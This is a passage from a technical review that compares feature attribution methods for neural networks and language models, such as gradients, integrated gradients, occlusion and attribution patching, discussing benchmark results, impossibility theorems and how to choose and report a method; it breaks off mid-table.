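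Huang and Chan's main test removes tokens at random, using each token's score as the probability of keeping it (or removing it, when testing comprehensiveness). In an earlier version of the test, methods with higher average scores kept more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and IG kept 18, so random scores looked better on sufficiency (0.132 against 0.089). To fix this, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text.

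No method dominated on sufficiency after this correction. On comprehensiveness with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the plain gradient (0.385) was slightly better than a random ranking (0.377), while gradient times input (0.372) and IG (0.366) were slightly worse. The researchers' own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models. But they chose its number of layers for each dataset and model using the same measures that they used to compare the methods, and they didn't tune the other methods this way.

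### Attribution to components inside a model

Interpretability researchers also want to know which internal components, such as attention heads, produce a behaviour. Activation patching is the counterpart of occlusion. It replaces one component's activation with the value from a second input and measures the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates that change from a gradient:

activation patching = M(a + δ) − M(a)

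attribution patching = ∇M(a) · δ

Here M is the output, a is the component's activation and δ is the change that the replacement makes. The second input is the reference. Activation patching needs a forward pass for every component, while attribution patching scores them all with a few passes. An IG version averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error in attribution patching's gradient estimate. The main term of this error is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. For M(a) = a², with a = 1 and δ = −1, the true effect is −1, but attribution patching gives −2. Adding the second-order term, which is 1, corrects the estimate. In real models this curvature comes mostly from later layers. The curvature from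 those layers was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it, so inspecting a component doesn't show whether its gradient score is reliable. A correction that computes the second-order term in five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of these scores. It is a benchmark for locating circuits, the parts of a model responsible for a task. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Others involve arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. To test sufficiency on components instead of words, the benchmark keeps between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, which are the connections between components, in order of their scores. It replaces the activations of the remaining edges with those from a counterfactual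 input and measures how closely the output matches the full model's.

The table gives averages over 11 combinations of task and model, calculated from the published scores. A perfect match scores 0.

| Score | Unit | Replacement used for scoring | Average distance from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | edges | – | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching | edges | counterfactual input | 0.075 |
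| Attribution patching | edges | average activation | 0.19 |
| IG version, path between inputs | edges | counterfactual input | 0.068 |
| IG version, path between activations | edges | counterfactual input | 0.095 |
| Attribution patching | whole components | counterfactual input | 0.39 |
| IG version | whole components | counterfactual input | 0.32 |

For edges, the gradient and IG scores were nearly equal. The IG version with a path between inputs was better in four of the 11 combinations, worse in three and tied in four. For whole components, the IG version was better in 10 of 11.

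The choice of unit made far more difference than the choice between gradients and IG, as the choice of format sometimes did for text. Part of this difference arises because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing edges when measuring size. The choice of replacement also mattered more than the choice of attribution method. Counterfactual inputs have an advantage here because the test itself uses them.

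Exact activation patching should set the standard for its approximations, but it was too slow to run on the two largest of the four models. It had the best score for the name task on GPT-2 (0.02, compared with 0.03 for both gradients and IG). On Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.49, much worse than gradients at 0.15 and IG at 0.02, and it also did badly on multiple-choice questions. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because its long running time forced them to use fewer examples. They also point out that patching one edge at a time may not predict the effect of replacing many together. The redundant tokens a and b in the four-token example show how this can happen.

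Small implementation details can also make two methods give different scores, even when both use one gradient. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that, with a single step, the benchmark's IG version computes the gradient at the counterfactual input, while attribution patching computes it at the original one.

The amount of compute IG needs depends on the path it follows. Zhang and Wang estimate that it takes 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more, yet Mueller and colleagues ran a faster version on a model of that size. Their version uses five steps and collects the gradients for all components along a single path between inputs. Following a separate path for each component takes many more passes, which probably explains the difference.

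### Agreement on sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* trains small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from such features in GPT-2, then applies attribution methods to the classifiers to score the features.

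SHAP, IG and a gradient-based score are identical on a linear probe, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right. The researchers therefore also trained a probe with a hidden layer. The three methods still agreed on that probe, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80.

To test the scores, the study increased each of 116 features in GPT-2 and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The correlation between the size of a feature's score and the size of this change was 0.279 for SHAP, 0.278 for IG and 0.197 for the gradient-based score. Only the SHAP and IG correlations were statistically significant. None of the three methods predicted the direction of the change. The paper concludes that agreement between methods is not evidence of causal faithfulness.

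That conclusion is sound, but the low correlations don't show that the methods failed. The methods explain the probe, while the intervention changes GPT-2. If the probe relies on features that GPT-2 hardly uses for this choice of words, even a perfect explanation of the probe would have a low correlation.

A second test used pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. The methods scored 0.792 at identifying the features that changed when a sentiment phrase was added, but 0.520 when a sentiment word was missing, where chance is 0.5. A feature that has dropped to zero is often close to its reference value, which leaves IG and similar methods little difference to attribute.

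### Image models and the choice of layer

Møller and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both found that IG outperformed the plain gradient on images. On transformers, though, gradients can be calculated in different ways. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) studies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer. On a vision transformer, a variant that treats the attention weights as fixed scored 0.711 for localisation, which measures how well attributions fall on the right part of the image. Using ordinary gradients through the attention blocks reduced the score to 0.624. The paper's own LRP variant had the best localisation on this model, ahead of methods designed for transformers, but good localisation doesn't prove faithfulness.

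Comparisons of attribution methods on image models can also confuse the effect of the method with the effect of the layer it is applied to. Researchers usually compute IG on the pixels, whereas Grad-CAM, a popular gradient method, scores positions in the last convolutional layer. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) applied the methods at the same layers and found that some of the apparent differences between them disappeared.

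Linearity explains part of this. In a network such as ResNet-50, only an average over positions and a linear classifier follow the last convolutional layer, so each logit is a linear function of that layer's activations. Gradient times activation, IG and occlusion must therefore give identical scores at that layer if all three use a zero reference. At the pixel level, the whole nonlinear network lies between the input and the output, so the scores can differ widely. A study that applies one method to pixels and another to the last layer may be measuring the effect of the layer rather than the method.

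### Orderings that repeat and orderings that reverse

Methods that remove or mask parts of the input often beat IG on tests that also remove parts. This was true of occlusion on mask-trained text classifiers, value zeroing on film reviews with Llama and Mistral, and RISE on images. The shared operation may explain some of this advantage, but it doesn't explain why occlusion also beat IG in the test with known sources, because that test doesn't score explanations by masking. IG did better at finding the answer token, on BoolQ, and in two of the three combinations where exact activation patching was practical.

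IG beats the plain gradient on convolutional image models, and the version of IG that scores whole components beats attribution patching. This advantage disappears when the methods score the input tokens of generative models. The reference is a more likely cause than too few steps, which can't be the whole explanation because IG still won the component benchmark with only five. A model can process a black image or the activations from a real sentence normally, but a prompt made of padding is unlike anything in most generative models' training data. Running IG with a natural counterfactual prompt as the reference, such as the Newport question with a different city in the passage, would test this.

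## Why no method wins on every property

Gradients, IG and occlusion each do well in some comparisons and badly in others. Several explanations could be true at once, but the one that needs the fewest assumptions is that the three methods measure different quantities.

### Three different quantities

The gradient describes how the model's output responds to a very small change in the input, occlusion describes the effect of a single deletion, and integrated gradients gives each feature a share of the total change in output from the reference input. These quantities differ in a nonlinear model, so computing them more accurately won't make them agree.

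The plain gradient differs from the other two even in a linear model. Suppose a loan model multiplies an applicant's income by 3, and that income is 0.1 on the model's scale. The gradient is 3, while IG and occlusion with a zero reference both give 0.3. An applicant who wants to know how much a higher income would help needs the gradient, while someone who wants to know how much income contributed to this decision needs the 0.3.

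Each property favours the method whose scores most resemble what the property measures. Comprehensiveness with one token removed is an occlusion score. Confidence indication adds up scores over all the tokens, which favours methods that satisfy completeness, such as integrated gradients. A test that adds slight noise to the input favours the gradient. One list of scores can't equal all three quantities, so no method can be best on every property when the set includes all three kinds.

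This argument assumes that the tests can detect the difference between methods, and sometimes they can't. Many tests use only the ranking, and three methods may give different scores but rank the same token first. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applies the gradient, IG and DeepLIFT to neural networks that plan delivery routes. The test changes the highest-scoring location and records how often the network's next decision changes. On average, the three methods' results were within 0.02 of one another, although the methods highlighted different kinds of features. So methods that measure different quantities can produce a reversal, but don't always.

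### Local approximations and the no-free-lunch theorem

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give this argument a mathematical form. They show that eight common methods all approximate the model f with a simpler model g, usually a linear one, in some neighbourhood of the input x₀:

g* = the g in G that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z

Here G is the set of simple models, Z is the distribution of changes ξ that defines the neighbourhood, and ℓ is the error. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the error.

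| Method | Where g has to fit | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | points extremely close to the input | derivatives |
| SmoothGrad | the input plus random noise | derivatives |
| Gradient times input | the last stretch of the line from zero to the input | derivatives |
| IG | the whole line from zero to the input | derivatives |
| Occlusion | the input with one feature set to zero | change in output |
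| LIME, Kernel SHAP | the input with random sets of features set to zero | output |

For IG, the derivatives to match are x₀ × ∇f(tx₀), for t between 0 and 1. Their average is the only list of weights that minimizes the average squared distance from them, and it is the IG formula with a zero reference.

For the curve f(x) = x² at x₀ = 1, whether the gradient or IG is more accurate depends on the size of the neighbourhood. The gradient is 2 and the IG score is 1, and using these as slopes gives two straight lines through the point (1, 1). At x = 0.9, the true value is 0.81, while the gradient's line gives 0.80 and IG's gives 0.90. At x = 0, the true value is 0, while the gradient's line gives −1 and IG's gives exactly 0.

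The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. Let d(f, G) be the largest error that the best model in G makes over all inputs. Han and colleagues prove that if an explanation g* has an error of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d(f, G). For x² between 0 and 1, the best straight line is x − 1/8, whose largest error is 0.125, so every line is off by at least 0.125 somewhere. IG's line is off by 0.25 at x = 0.5, and the gradient's is off by 1 at x = 0.

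The theorem requires only that the error measure be zero exactly when f and g agree throughout the neighbourhood. It makes no assumption about the type of model or data. If f belongs to G, for example when f is linear and G is the class of linear functions, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem imposes no constraint.

In the proof, the second neighbourhood is the straight line from x₀ to the input where g* has its largest error. The largest error on this line is therefore the largest error g* makes anywhere, which is at least d(f, G), the largest error of the best model in G.

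The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood extends to the worst possible input, which may be far from anything a researcher would test. The theorem also shows only that every explanation is poor somewhere, which doesn't mean that every method is best somewhere. For example, the line x + 5 is further from the curve than IG's line at every point between 0 and 1, and this is consistent with the theorem. One method could therefore do better than the others in every neighbourhood that people care about.

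An experiment by Han and colleagues is better evidence that no method wins on every test. They explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country, then changed the features with the lowest scores. If an explanation is good, changing those features should barely affect the prediction. Occlusion, integrated gradients, gradient times input, LIME and Kernel SHAP did best when the features were set to zero. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added instead, even though the network and the explanations were the same. The pattern also held for the features with the highest scores and for a second dataset of loan applications.

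Results on text fit the theory less well. Masking removes whole tokens, so it should favour occlusion over gradients, but in the 2020 experiments gradient times input with the L2 norm beat occlusion on masking area in all nine combinations. The theory can't explain this result because it doesn't cover unsigned scores. Han and colleagues point out that such scores are not valid local approximations, because a linear model with only positive weights can't reproduce one that has negative weights.

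### Infidelity and the choice of perturbations

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, build the neighbourhood into the measure itself. Their measure, infidelity, compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that occurs:

infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of scores and I is a random change subtracted from the input. The product I · φ is the predicted drop in output, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. A lower value of the measure is better.

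Minimising infidelity is a least-squares regression of the actual drops on the changes, so the best scores have a formula:

φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))]

The formula requires E[I Iᵀ] to be invertible, which means that the changes must vary enough to tell the features apart. The best scores then depend on which changes the researcher chooses:

| Changes to the input | Explanation with the lowest infidelity |
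|---|---|
| one feature, by an amount approaching zero | gradient |
| one feature, set to zero | occlusion |
| random sets of features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Shapley values |
| all features, set to the reference | any explanation that satisfies completeness, including IG |

In every row except the first, multiplying the scores by the size of the change gives the usual form of the method. The last row allows only one change, so the regression has many solutions, and IG is just one of them.

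The ranking of the methods can reverse even without noise. For example, for f = x²y at x = y = 1 with a zero reference, the gradient is (2, 1), the occlusion scores are (1, 1) and the IG scores are (2/3, 1/3). The table gives the infidelity of each method. In its first two rows, x and y are equally likely to change.

| Change to the input | Gradient | Occlusion | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower one input by 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.0041 | 0.0098 |
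| delete one input | 0.5 | 0 | 0.28 |
| delete both inputs | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Each method is best in one row. If the test deletes x, y or both with equal probability, scores of 2/3 for each input give the lowest infidelity, 0.11, but none of the three methods produces them. Infidelity is 0.19 for IG and 0.33 for occlusion.

No two scores can predict all three deletions exactly, because each would have to be 1 and their sum would also have to be 1. Adding a third score of −1 for the pair solves the problem. Similarly, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can't describe some very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, while scores for groups can. The single-token format that most methods share may therefore be part of the reason that none of them wins on every property.

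Yeh and colleagues tested infidelity on images by removing random squares. On the CIFAR-10 dataset, the explanation optimised for square removal had the lowest infidelity at 2.27, compared with 5.78 for SHAP, 15.99 for gradient times input and 16.03 for IG. When they used SHAP's own perturbations instead, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. Both results follow from the mathematics, so they confirm the theory but don't show which explanation is more useful.

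Arguably, some perturbations are more reasonable than others, and once a researcher has a good reason to choose one distribution, there is a best explanation for it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* takes this approach, defining faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions and requiring that the model's training covered them. This narrows the choice considerably, but a model trained on masked text would still support tests that mask one token, ten tokens or nearly all of them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations differently, and argues that choosing between them is therefore not neutral.

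### An impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more specific limit on IG and SHAP. The limit applies to every method that satisfies completeness and is linear in the sense that, if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and wants to know how the model behaves near the input, such as whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test and ask what share of correct answers the person can guarantee for any rising model and for any falling one. If the method is complete and linear, the two shares can't add up to more than 1. A coin toss does equally well, since it is right half the time in each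 case.

The first assumption is that the feature varies continuously around its actual value and the reference includes values outside the range that the question is about. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this second condition.

Two functions of one feature show why the theorem holds. Let the input be 1 and the reference 0. The first function is f(x) = x. The second rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both equal 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both cases, although the first function is rising at the input and the second is falling. The same construction works for any pair of behaviours, because one can adjust the function outside the range of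 interest until the scores match. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

The plain gradient is 1 for the first function and −1 for the second, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes the gradient can always detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Occlusion isn't complete, so the theorem about complete methods doesn't cover it, but it fails in the same way as IG because it gives both functions a score of 1.

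A worst-case result may have little bearing on the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result. For functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a random a and a suitable reference, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the actual slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. The tasks were to tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing. Something other than completeness must explain the gradient's failure on images. One possibility is that a gradient can't describe changes as large as those in the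 test, which altered each pixel by up to 10% of its range.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which the scores do reveal the behaviour, or to the question of how the output differs from the reference output, which is what IG measures. It also has limited relevance to highlighted text, because a reader usually wants to know whether a word mattered, not what would happen if one of its 768 embedding numbers rose slightly. The continuity assumption fails when a feature has only two values, present and absent.

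The theorem covers only complete and linear methods and one kind of question, so Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more broadly that a single explanation of one prediction provides no tangible information about the model's decision function unless one knows that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs.

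### The dispute over completeness

Even if completeness makes IG lose information about local behaviour, its defenders usually argue that it gives the scores a meaning. Without it, a score of 0.4 has no unit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness grounds the scores' size and sign.

Defenders also argue that IG follows from a short list of reasonable axioms. Besides completeness, these require that two networks computing the same function get the same scores, that a feature with no effect gets a score of zero, and that the scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their scores. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), however, these axioms narrow the choice only to path methods. Choosing IG's straight line over other paths takes further axioms.

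The impossibility theorem doesn't refute this defence. In the two-function example, both functions rise by 1 between the reference and the input, so equal scores correctly account for that rise. They mislead only someone who takes a positive score to mean that increasing the feature would increase the output.

A more direct criticism is that completeness is too easy to achieve. In *Soft Local Completeness*, Haddad, Barkan and colleagues point out that giving every pixel the same score, scaled so that the scores sum to the change in output, satisfies completeness but explains nothing. They add that several methods without completeness do well in faithfulness tests, so the property is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

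Haddad and colleagues propose seeking completeness in many parts of the image at once. For each random mask, the scores of the visible pixels should add up to the difference between the model's output for the masked image and its output for a black one. They acknowledge that there may be no set of scores that satisfies all these conditions, so their method minimises the average squared gap. This is very close to minimising infidelity, and it also depends on the researcher's choice of masks.

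*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that completeness conflicts with another natural requirement, that a feature with no effect within a small distance of the input should get a score of zero. In the function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to argue against the gradient, when the input is on the flat part, this requirement gives a score of zero but completeness requires 1. The gradient meets the zero-score requirement and IG meets completeness, but no method can meet both.

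This proves that some axioms are incompatible, but comparisons of methods usually measure other properties. The incompatibility affects how methods rank only if the measured properties depend on those axioms, as confidence indication appears to depend on completeness.

### Conflicts between properties

Some properties conflict because of the model. If a classifier relies on words that people ignore, ranking those words highly improves comprehensiveness but lowers agreement with human annotations, so no method can be best on both for that model.

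Yeh and colleagues built a case like this from pictures with a photograph of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one classifier on correctly matched pairs, and it relied on the photograph. They trained a second after replacing 60% of the photographs at random, and it relied on the caption. The second classifier was 98% accurate with only the caption and no better than chance with only the photograph. Someone asked to mark the evidence for "bird" would probably mark the photographed bird, which this classifier ignored.

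Sixteen people then looked at explanations and had to say which half of the picture each classifier relied on. Their accuracy was 47% with gradients, 53% with integrated gradients and 88% with an explanation optimised for low infidelity, compared with 50% for guessing. A faithful explanation can therefore help people even when the model's evidence isn't what they would have chosen. However, the optimised explanation had an advantage because its perturbations removed exactly one half of the picture at a time.

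The conflict between faithfulness and human agreement depends on the model. If a classifier relies on the words that people mark, one method can do well on both. The conflict also can't explain why occlusion beats integrated gradients on one test of faithfulness and loses on another, since neither test measures human agreement.

Other conflicts arise from the measures themselves. Yeh and colleagues define the sensitivity of an explanation as the largest change in its scores when the input changes slightly. Lower values are better, so an explanation that gives the same scores for every input is perfect by this measure, even though it is otherwise useless. Complexity has a similar flaw, as the gradient's perfect score in the four-token example showed.

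*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a conflict between faithfulness and stability. Suppose "dull" and "boring" nearly always occur together in film reviews. Two copies of a classifier could be equally accurate while one relies more on "dull" and the other on "boring". A ranking that stays the same for both copies is then unfaithful to one of them, unless it allows ties. The paper proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and free of ties in any such situation. This matters for any comparison that rewards methods for giving similar explanations to different copies of a model. Rationale consistency partly avoids the problem because it requires similar explanations only when the copies' activations are similar.

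Two properties that conflict at the extremes can still improve together elsewhere. When Yeh and colleagues averaged gradients over noisy copies of handwritten digits, sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity fell from 4.12 to 1.84, an improvement in both. The plain gradient scored worse on both because it was noisy, not because of a trade-off between them.

### Noisy measures and poor settings as a rival account

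That result supports a different explanation for why no method wins, which is that researchers test badly configured methods with unreliable measures. If so, one well-configured method could still come first on every test of faithfulness.

Some published reversals in how methods rank come from comparing different settings as much as different methods. Switching from averaging to the L2 norm moved gradient times input from well behind occlusion to ahead of it on human agreement. When Hase and colleagues trained BERT on masked text, LIME's lead over integrated gradients shrank in all ten comparisons.

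*DeepFaith* (2025) supports the rival account by proving that, under certain conditions, a single way of explaining predictions is optimal on ten faithfulness measures, including infidelity, deletion and insertion. One condition is that the effect of keeping a set of features is negatively correlated with the effect of removing it. Redundancy can prevent this correlation. In the four-token example, the ranking with the best average comprehensiveness has an average sufficiency of 0.47, while another ranking achieves a better 0.27, so the theorem's conditions can't hold for that model. The theorem also concerns an ideal explanation, which gradients, IG and occlusion may not closely approximate.

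If noise causes the reversals in ranking, they should be irregular and fade as researchers add texts and training seeds. If poor settings cause them, one configuration of one method should stay ahead when the test changes. If the methods measure different things, the best-scoring method should change with the type of perturbation, in the direction the theory predicts, and more data should make the pattern clearer.

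The tests on life expectancy and loan data support the last prediction, because the best-scoring method changed with the perturbation while the explanations stayed the same. The function x²y shows that the ranking can reverse without any noise. Neither result shows how much of the disagreement on text has the same cause.

An experiment on text could separate the accounts by training several copies of a classifier on masked inputs and applying each method with both signed and unsigned scores and with several references. It would then put every explanation through three tests: adding slight noise to the embeddings, masking one token, and masking most of the text. The theory predicts that gradients will do best on the noise test and occlusion on the single-token test. It also predicts that IG will do relatively well when most of the text is masked, if its reference is the fully masked text.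 If the same configuration did best on all three tests for every copy, the rival account would be right about faithfulness.

A simpler check would be to measure how often the condition in *DeepFaith* holds. For a sample of short texts, one could remove each small set of tokens, then keep only that set, and see whether the sets that weaken the prediction most when removed also preserve it best when kept alone. If they usually do, a single ranking could do well on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and redundancy would be a minor problem in practice.

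## Choosing a method and reporting a comparison

Because the best-scoring method changes with the test, choosing one starts with what the explanation is for. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the question that the explanation must answer.
2. Pick the property that matters most for that question, and a test of it.
3. Shortlist the methods that model access and the computing budget allow.
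4. Fix the settings on held-out texts, which play no part in the final comparison.
5. Run several methods, with a random ranking and an untrained model as controls.
6. Report each property separately, with its variation between training seeds.

### From a question to a shortlist

The table matches questions about the stick example to methods and tests.

| Question | Method | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Would the classifier still predict contradiction without "empty-handed"? | occlusion | mask one token |
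| How much did each word add, compared with an empty input? | IG | mask many tokens, using IG's reference |
| How sensitive is the output to slight changes in the embeddings? | plain gradient | add slight noise |
| Which words would a reader accept as reasons? | any | agreement with human annotations |
| Can a person predict what the classifier will do? | any | user study |

In the first three rows, each test tends to favour the method beside it, but this doesn't matter to someone who needs to answer that row's question.

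Only occlusion works without access to the model's weights, but the model's output should include logits or probabilities. If an online service returns only a label, removing one word will usually leave the label unchanged, so most words will score zero.

### The cost of a 500-token input

The third column assumes that a backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, a common rule of thumb.

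| Method | Passes | Cost in forward passes | Batches of up to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3 | 1 |
| IG, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 150 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 501 forward | 501 | 16 |

Batching lets a graphics processor handle many altered copies of the text at once, which shortens the wait. The model still processes 501 copies for occlusion, so a service that charges by the token would charge for about 250,000 tokens. IG often needs smaller batches than occlusion because a backward pass has to keep intermediate results in memory.

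Suppose the budget is one million passes and the comparison uses three training seeds. The three methods together need 603 passes per text. Testing their rankings and a random ranking for comprehensiveness and sufficiency at five cut-offs takes another 40. With 500 texts, the total is 643 × 500 × 3 = 964,500 passes. The remaining passes are enough to run the methods on an untrained model for about 50 texts.

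Masking blocks of five tokens would reduce occlusion to 101 passes per text. But occlusion would then score blocks instead of single tokens, so any difference from IG could come from the longer units.

### Settings and controls

Since settings such as the reference input can change the order of the methods, every method should get the same amount of tuning.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) applies gradients, IG and occlusion to image classifiers, with settings chosen by inspecting example explanations instead of optimising an evaluation measure. This avoids tuning a method to that measure, but it may favour settings that produce convincing-looking explanations.

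Comparing an explanation with a random ranking can reveal failures that raw scores don't show. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared attention and gradient explanations with randomly chosen tokens. For seven generative models and four English datasets, they kept the top 20% of tokens and deleted the rest. The win rate is the share of 50 random selections that preserved the prediction less well than the explanation did. It was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method, mostly for gradients. Some of these were practically equal to chance, such as 49.6%, but the gradient's 29.5% for GPT-2 on e-SNLI was clearly worse.

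The way a test removes tokens can also reverse the ranking of the methods. For a Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI, attention had a win rate of 86.4% and the gradient 83.7% when the test deleted the other tokens. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced those tokens with words from other examples, attention's win rate fell to 42.6%, while the gradient's barely changed, at 83.4%.

### Measuring disagreement between methods

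For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared, and compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

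Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these habits. The table shows four of them for the four-token example, where IG ranks the tokens a, b, c, d and occlusion ranks them c, d, a, b. The first two measures use the top three tokens.

| Measure | What it records | IG and occlusion | Two random rankings, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of top tokens in common | 0.67 | 0.75 |
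| Rank agreement | share in common and in the same position | 0 | 0.25 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over all tokens | −0.6 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of token pairs in the same order | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The other two measures are versions of feature and rank agreement that also require matching signs.

Two random rankings of n tokens share, on average, a fraction k/n of their top k tokens. An overlap of 0.67 is therefore below chance when k/n is greater than 0.67. A comparison should report k/n alongside the overlap or show the overlap at several values of k.

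The same caution applies to Krishna and colleagues' own results. They compared the plain gradient, gradient times input, IG, SmoothGrad, LIME and Kernel SHAP, but not occlusion. One of their datasets, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants using seven features. Any two sets of five of these features share at least three, so feature agreement on the top five can't fall below 0.6.

On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with IG, but the two pairs agreed only weakly with each other. This is consistent with the first pair describing sensitivity and the second describing contributions.

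On news texts, Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of the average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which they interpret as disagreement on over 90% of the top words. This interpretation overstates the disagreement, because moving every word down one place would reduce rank agreement to zero while keeping nearly the same top words. The plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

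In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for a COMPAS prediction and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7.0%. The most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%) and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

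Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. Choosing the explanation that matches intuition selects for plausibility, so it could hide the unexpected behaviour the explanation was supposed to reveal.

Sarpong and Commey recommend several checks before treating a disagreement between two methods as real. The first is to confirm that both methods explain the same output and score the same units. The next is to compare their references and their definitions of a missing feature. The last is to rerun each method with more computation to measure its approximation error.

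They also argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share a reference, a path and a type of perturbation, but this is too strict. In the four-token example, IG gives a and b high scores and occlusion gives them zero, even when both use the same reference. This difference suggests that the tokens are redundant, and masking both together would confirm it.

Disagreement should also be measured on more than one trained model. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) ranked pairs of methods by how much they disagreed and compared these rankings between models. When disagreement was measured by top-feature overlap, the correlation between models' rankings was only about 0.65. The analysis appears to include only statistically significant correlations, so the typical value may be lower.

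### When averaging several methods helps

*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) relates averaging attributions to a standard result about combined predictions. Under squared error, the error of the average equals the mean error of the individual attributions minus their variance around that average. The average therefore can't have a larger error than the individual attributions have on average, but it can have a larger error than the best of them.

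The function f = x²y shows both effects. Averaging its gradient, occlusion and IG scores gives 1.22 for x and 0.78 for y. The table shows infidelity, where lower is better.

| Change to the input | Averaged explanation | Mean of the three methods' infidelities | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower one input by 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0046 | gradient, 0.00005 |
| delete one input | 0.05 | 0.26 | occlusion, 0 |
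| delete both inputs | 1 | 1.67 | IG, 0 |

Someone who knows which change matters should use the method that measures it. Otherwise, the averaged explanation is a reasonable compromise.

Averaging works best on independent random errors, such as those from repeated runs of LIME. It can also reduce variation between trained models. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that, among rules that give interchangeable features equal scores, an equally weighted average over independently trained models gives the most stable ordering of the other features. But the average describes the models as a group, so it may not fit the one in use.

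Averaging scores across methods can also hide an important feature when the scores have opposite signs. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) gives the example of a feature with scores of v, v and −2v from three methods. The average is zero, so the feature looks irrelevant even though it is important according to all three methods. The paper instead averages the methods' rankings and adds a penalty when the scores' signs conflict.

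The empirical gains from aggregation can be small. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) reports only a slight reduction in complexity. *Provably Better Explanations* chooses weights that optimise infidelity or sensitivity, so an improvement on the optimised measure needs confirmation on another.

### Why one overall score is a poor basis for choice

Any average across properties needs weights, and which method ranks first can depend on them. In the 2020 results for BERT on e-SNLI, gradient times input with the L2 norm had the best masking area, and LIME had the best balanced confidence error. The table rescales both properties so that the random ranking scores 0 and the best method scores 1.

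| | Gradient times input | LIME |
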